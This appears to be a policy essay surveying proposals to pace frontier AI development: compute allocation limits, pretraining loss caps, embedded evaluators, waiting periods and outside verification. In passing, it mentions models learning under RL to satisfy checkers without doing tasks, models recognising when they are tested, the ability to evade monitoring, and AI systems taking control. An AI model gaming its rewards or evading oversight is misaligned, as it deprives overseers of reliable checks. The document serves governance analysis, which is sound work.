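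The 30 published project descriptions would help against mislabelling. The company picks the projects at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute it reports as other R&D goes to capabilities research, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears among the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. In the paced example, a tenth of that category is only about 1% of the company's compute. The check works only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for readers to recognise a mislabelled project.

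Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6% even if a company tries hard to cheat, though nobody has built such a system. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%. That is still far below 66%, so the audit could confirm a large shift, but it would be much less useful for checking whether a company had gone from 20% to 17%.

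### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen's category covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training, and the inference that supports these activities. They admit that the category is not crisply defined and has many edge cases.

Much safety research is hard to classify because it can also improve a company's products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide training, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Testing a model for dangerous abilities protects the public, but the developer can also use the results to decide what to improve. Product work can be hard to classify too, since a team that adapts a model for accountants may discover a method that improves the model at everything.

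In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that reasonable experts would usually agree on and that companies couldn't escape by renaming their projects. They would exempt some narrow safety and product work but count doubtful cases as capabilities research. They reject the simpler option of counting everything a company does, because it would leave no compute for safety research and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the exemptions cause too many disputes, however, they suggest dropping them.

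They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Barnett (2025) gives a reason to doubt this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The requirements of the more compute-intensive ones doubled each year, but developers limited to eight H100s could still have produced about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

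But half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grew with scale. Barnett's list also covers only pretraining, and RL experiments need more compute to produce useful results. A limit on research compute would probably slow a leading developer, but small experiments would continue.

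### How much a limit would slow progress

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have expanded its R&D compute so that its faster researchers could test their ideas, and that this expansion puts AI's share below half. If so, limits on R&D compute would address one of the main causes of the acceleration.

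The same formula gives a rough estimate for Dean and Larsen's example. Cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the original amount. With the same amount of labour, research would run at 0.30^0.45, or 58%, of its former speed. But AI agents do some of the labour, and they need compute too. If labour fell in proportion to compute, research would run at 30% of its former speed, so the actual figure is probably between 30% and 58%.

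A limit on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research weakens as the company's total compute grows. If that total grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, a company that cuts its capabilities share from 66% to 20% will be back to its original amount of capabilities compute in about ten months. With a limit of 15%, it would take 13 months. A forum post titled *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute, which would not loosen as the company grows. Its author considers such a cap less harmful than taxing tokens, banning new data centres or pausing training runs for six months.

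In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement. They aren't very confident in any one detail, and published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

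*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier plan from the same group, the AI Futures Project, explains why the group chose compute. Ideally, a government would set a ceiling on risk and let companies decide how to stay below it. A company could choose safer but less efficient methods, or move faster when it had good evidence of safety. But risk estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or ill-intentioned government could more easily misuse them. Officials could also dispute the share of compute a company devotes to an activity, but they would be arguing about logged computing jobs.

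### A shared limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limits on pretraining loss, a result of research, instead of on the resources that go into research. When he published OpenAI's loss curve in November 2026, he argued that better compression is the main source of new and surprising capabilities. If so, loss would be a shared measure of general intelligence, whether people or AI systems do the research.

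*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki doesn't know which new capabilities will appear once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, so testers may not be looking for them. He expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. Developers would therefore promise not to cross a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

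The main advantage of a pretraining loss limit over a FLOP threshold is that nobody has to lower the limit when pretraining becomes more efficient. A loss of 0.70 counts the same even if a developer reaches it with a tenth of the compute. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute for this reason, but isn't sure that loss is exactly the right measure for pacing. METR's Ajeya Cotra called loss a natural measure to track and set limits around.

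Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen and colleagues list in their assessment for the AI Futures Project. The first is that companies' losses are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all leading developers.

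The second weakness is that a loss figure doesn't show which dangers to prepare for. A developer can learn from a test of hacking ability that it needs better safeguards against hackers, but it can't learn this from a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.73.

The third is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. The fourth is that nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach, so nobody can tell how close a given limit is to the best that pretraining can achieve. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. Lowering it to a limit of 0.70 would be 38% of the remaining possible reduction if the lowest reachable loss is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

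### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data and agreed that companies need to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But he gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone.

His first concerns RL. A loss limit of 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876, AECI 137) but allowed o3 (loss 0.902, AECI 149). It would also have treated Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet as the same model, even though their scores rose by ten points.

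Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change a model's loss without making the model less useful. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises him as saying that the make-up of the training and the format of the test can both affect the loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing the letter is infinite.

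A subtler trick would be to mix each of the model's predictions with 10% random guessing, spread evenly over all possible tokens. The model's first choice would stay the same at every step, but the probability of each correct token would fall by almost 10%, raising the loss by about 0.105. That increase is 70% of OpenAI's reduction in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The company could undo the change at any time.

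An auditor who could read the code would catch either trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes made for honest reasons. A company might start training models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and the standard loss would no longer measure what the models were trained to do. If a model seemed suspicious, auditors could train it further to bring out hidden ability, but this might not fully recover its performance.

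The third objection is that a limit would push developers to do more RL, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. RL rewards a model for results, so the model can learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task properly, and heavy RL may produce more of this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also sees a risk that developers would use the time to find better training methods. Lorica thinks we should pay at least as much attention to the share of development that AI does, and to progress in monitoring AI systems, as to the usual performance measures.

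Kaplan's alternative is to combine several measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Combining measures would cover RL, but developers would have to agree on more numbers before setting a limit, and each number would have its own loopholes.

### Progress that companies save up

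Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development. Their main concern, apart from gaming, is overhang, meaning progress a company has made but isn't allowed to use. If pretraining efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year while a limit holds for six months, a company could start its next run with methods about 2.4 times as efficient. Capabilities would then jump when the limit ended or the company broke it. The unused methods could also leak to a developer that never accepted the limit.

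Other proposals have the same problem. A company that shifts compute to its customers can shift it back, and a company that waits before using a new model still has the model. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time did good. Developers could also lift a limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would like Pachocki's proposal much better if it also restricted research into pretraining methods, which would require monitoring that research.

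They are less concerned that pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from RL, because a partial limit would still be a start and developers could add others. That reply is weaker if Kaplan is right about incentives, since a partial limit would then slow pretraining but also shift research into RL. If more RL can turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, as Larsen and colleagues think possible, a loss limit alone could fail when it was most needed.

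### Evaluators inside companies

Both proposals need someone the company does not control to check its figures. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. The leading companies had already pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

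An evaluator with this kind of access could compare a company's compute log with its bills and cluster records, read the code behind a sample of jobs, and measure a new model's loss on text the company has never seen. The evaluator would need to publish only a few figures and a judgement on whether they are right, so the company's methods could stay private.

Anthropic's first trial with METR shows how much the public would have to take on trust. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on evidence Anthropic had redacted. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Checking an allocation report should be easier than judging how fast research is accelerating, but Anthropic considers compute and training information commercially sensitive. Publishing the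 shares of compute without the totals would reveal less to competitors.

### Waiting periods and voluntary delays

Another way to slow research is to make a developer wait before it uses a new model internally. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

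Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. One likely reason is that research continues during the delay. If methods become six times more efficient each year, they become about 23% more efficient in six weeks, so the delayed run should produce a better model than the original would have. Anthropic can also use the idle chips for experiments, and its rivals have not promised to wait.

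The 14-day rule could have a slightly larger effect because it applies to every new model. If research speed doubles with each year of improvement in the models that researchers use, as in the earlier example, using models that are two weeks older slows research by a little under 3%, or about ten days a year. The gain is small, but the two weeks also give evaluators time to test a model before researchers use it to help build its successor.

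A waiting period is hard to verify without a record of the company's compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this is true of nearly every limit on AI research except switching off the chips. A company could follow the rule on the chips that auditors can see and break it on the others. An auditor with a complete log could search for the new model's name to check whether anyone had used it for research during the 14-day waiting period. Lifland has only medium confidence in the overall argument, but this part seems sound for any rule about what a company does internally.

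Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This makes misuse harder but doesn't slow research, since staff can keep using the unreleased models after the 14 days. If the pause lasts, the public will see new capabilities even later, and embedded evaluators will become a more important source of information about them.

### What outsiders can check without cooperation

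Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute without its help. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute capacity used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division, including chips they rent from other companies. Such estimates, together with records from chip sellers and cloud providers, could help enforce a cap on a company's total compute.

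Outsiders can learn much less about how a company divides its compute than about how much it has. Power and network data can sometimes distinguish pretraining from inference, but a safety experiment may use the same chips, software and models as a capabilities experiment. Financial filings are more informative because the law penalises false statements. Anthropic's filing showed a rough split between R&D and serving customers, but only in dollars and for a six-month period. Private companies don't have to publish comparable accounts, and a large company such as Google can report its AI research together with other spending.

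Outsiders can't measure the pretraining loss of a closed model either. They would need the probability that the model gave to each correct token before RL, and customers normally have access only to the finished model. Outsiders can measure the loss of an open-weight model if its developer releases the pretrained version. But a loss limit is meant to stop the newest internal models, which outsiders can't test at all. They also can't check whether a company follows a 14-day waiting period, unless an employee reports a violation.

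Outsiders can test a model's capabilities without the developer's help once it is public, but by then the developer has usually had it for two or three months. To check internal work in time, a government would have to require access by law. The SAFE AI Act would do this by placing evaluators inside companies. Even then, the evaluators would need to compare the company's log with outside estimates of its total compute, because a company willing to break the rules could leave some chips out of the log.
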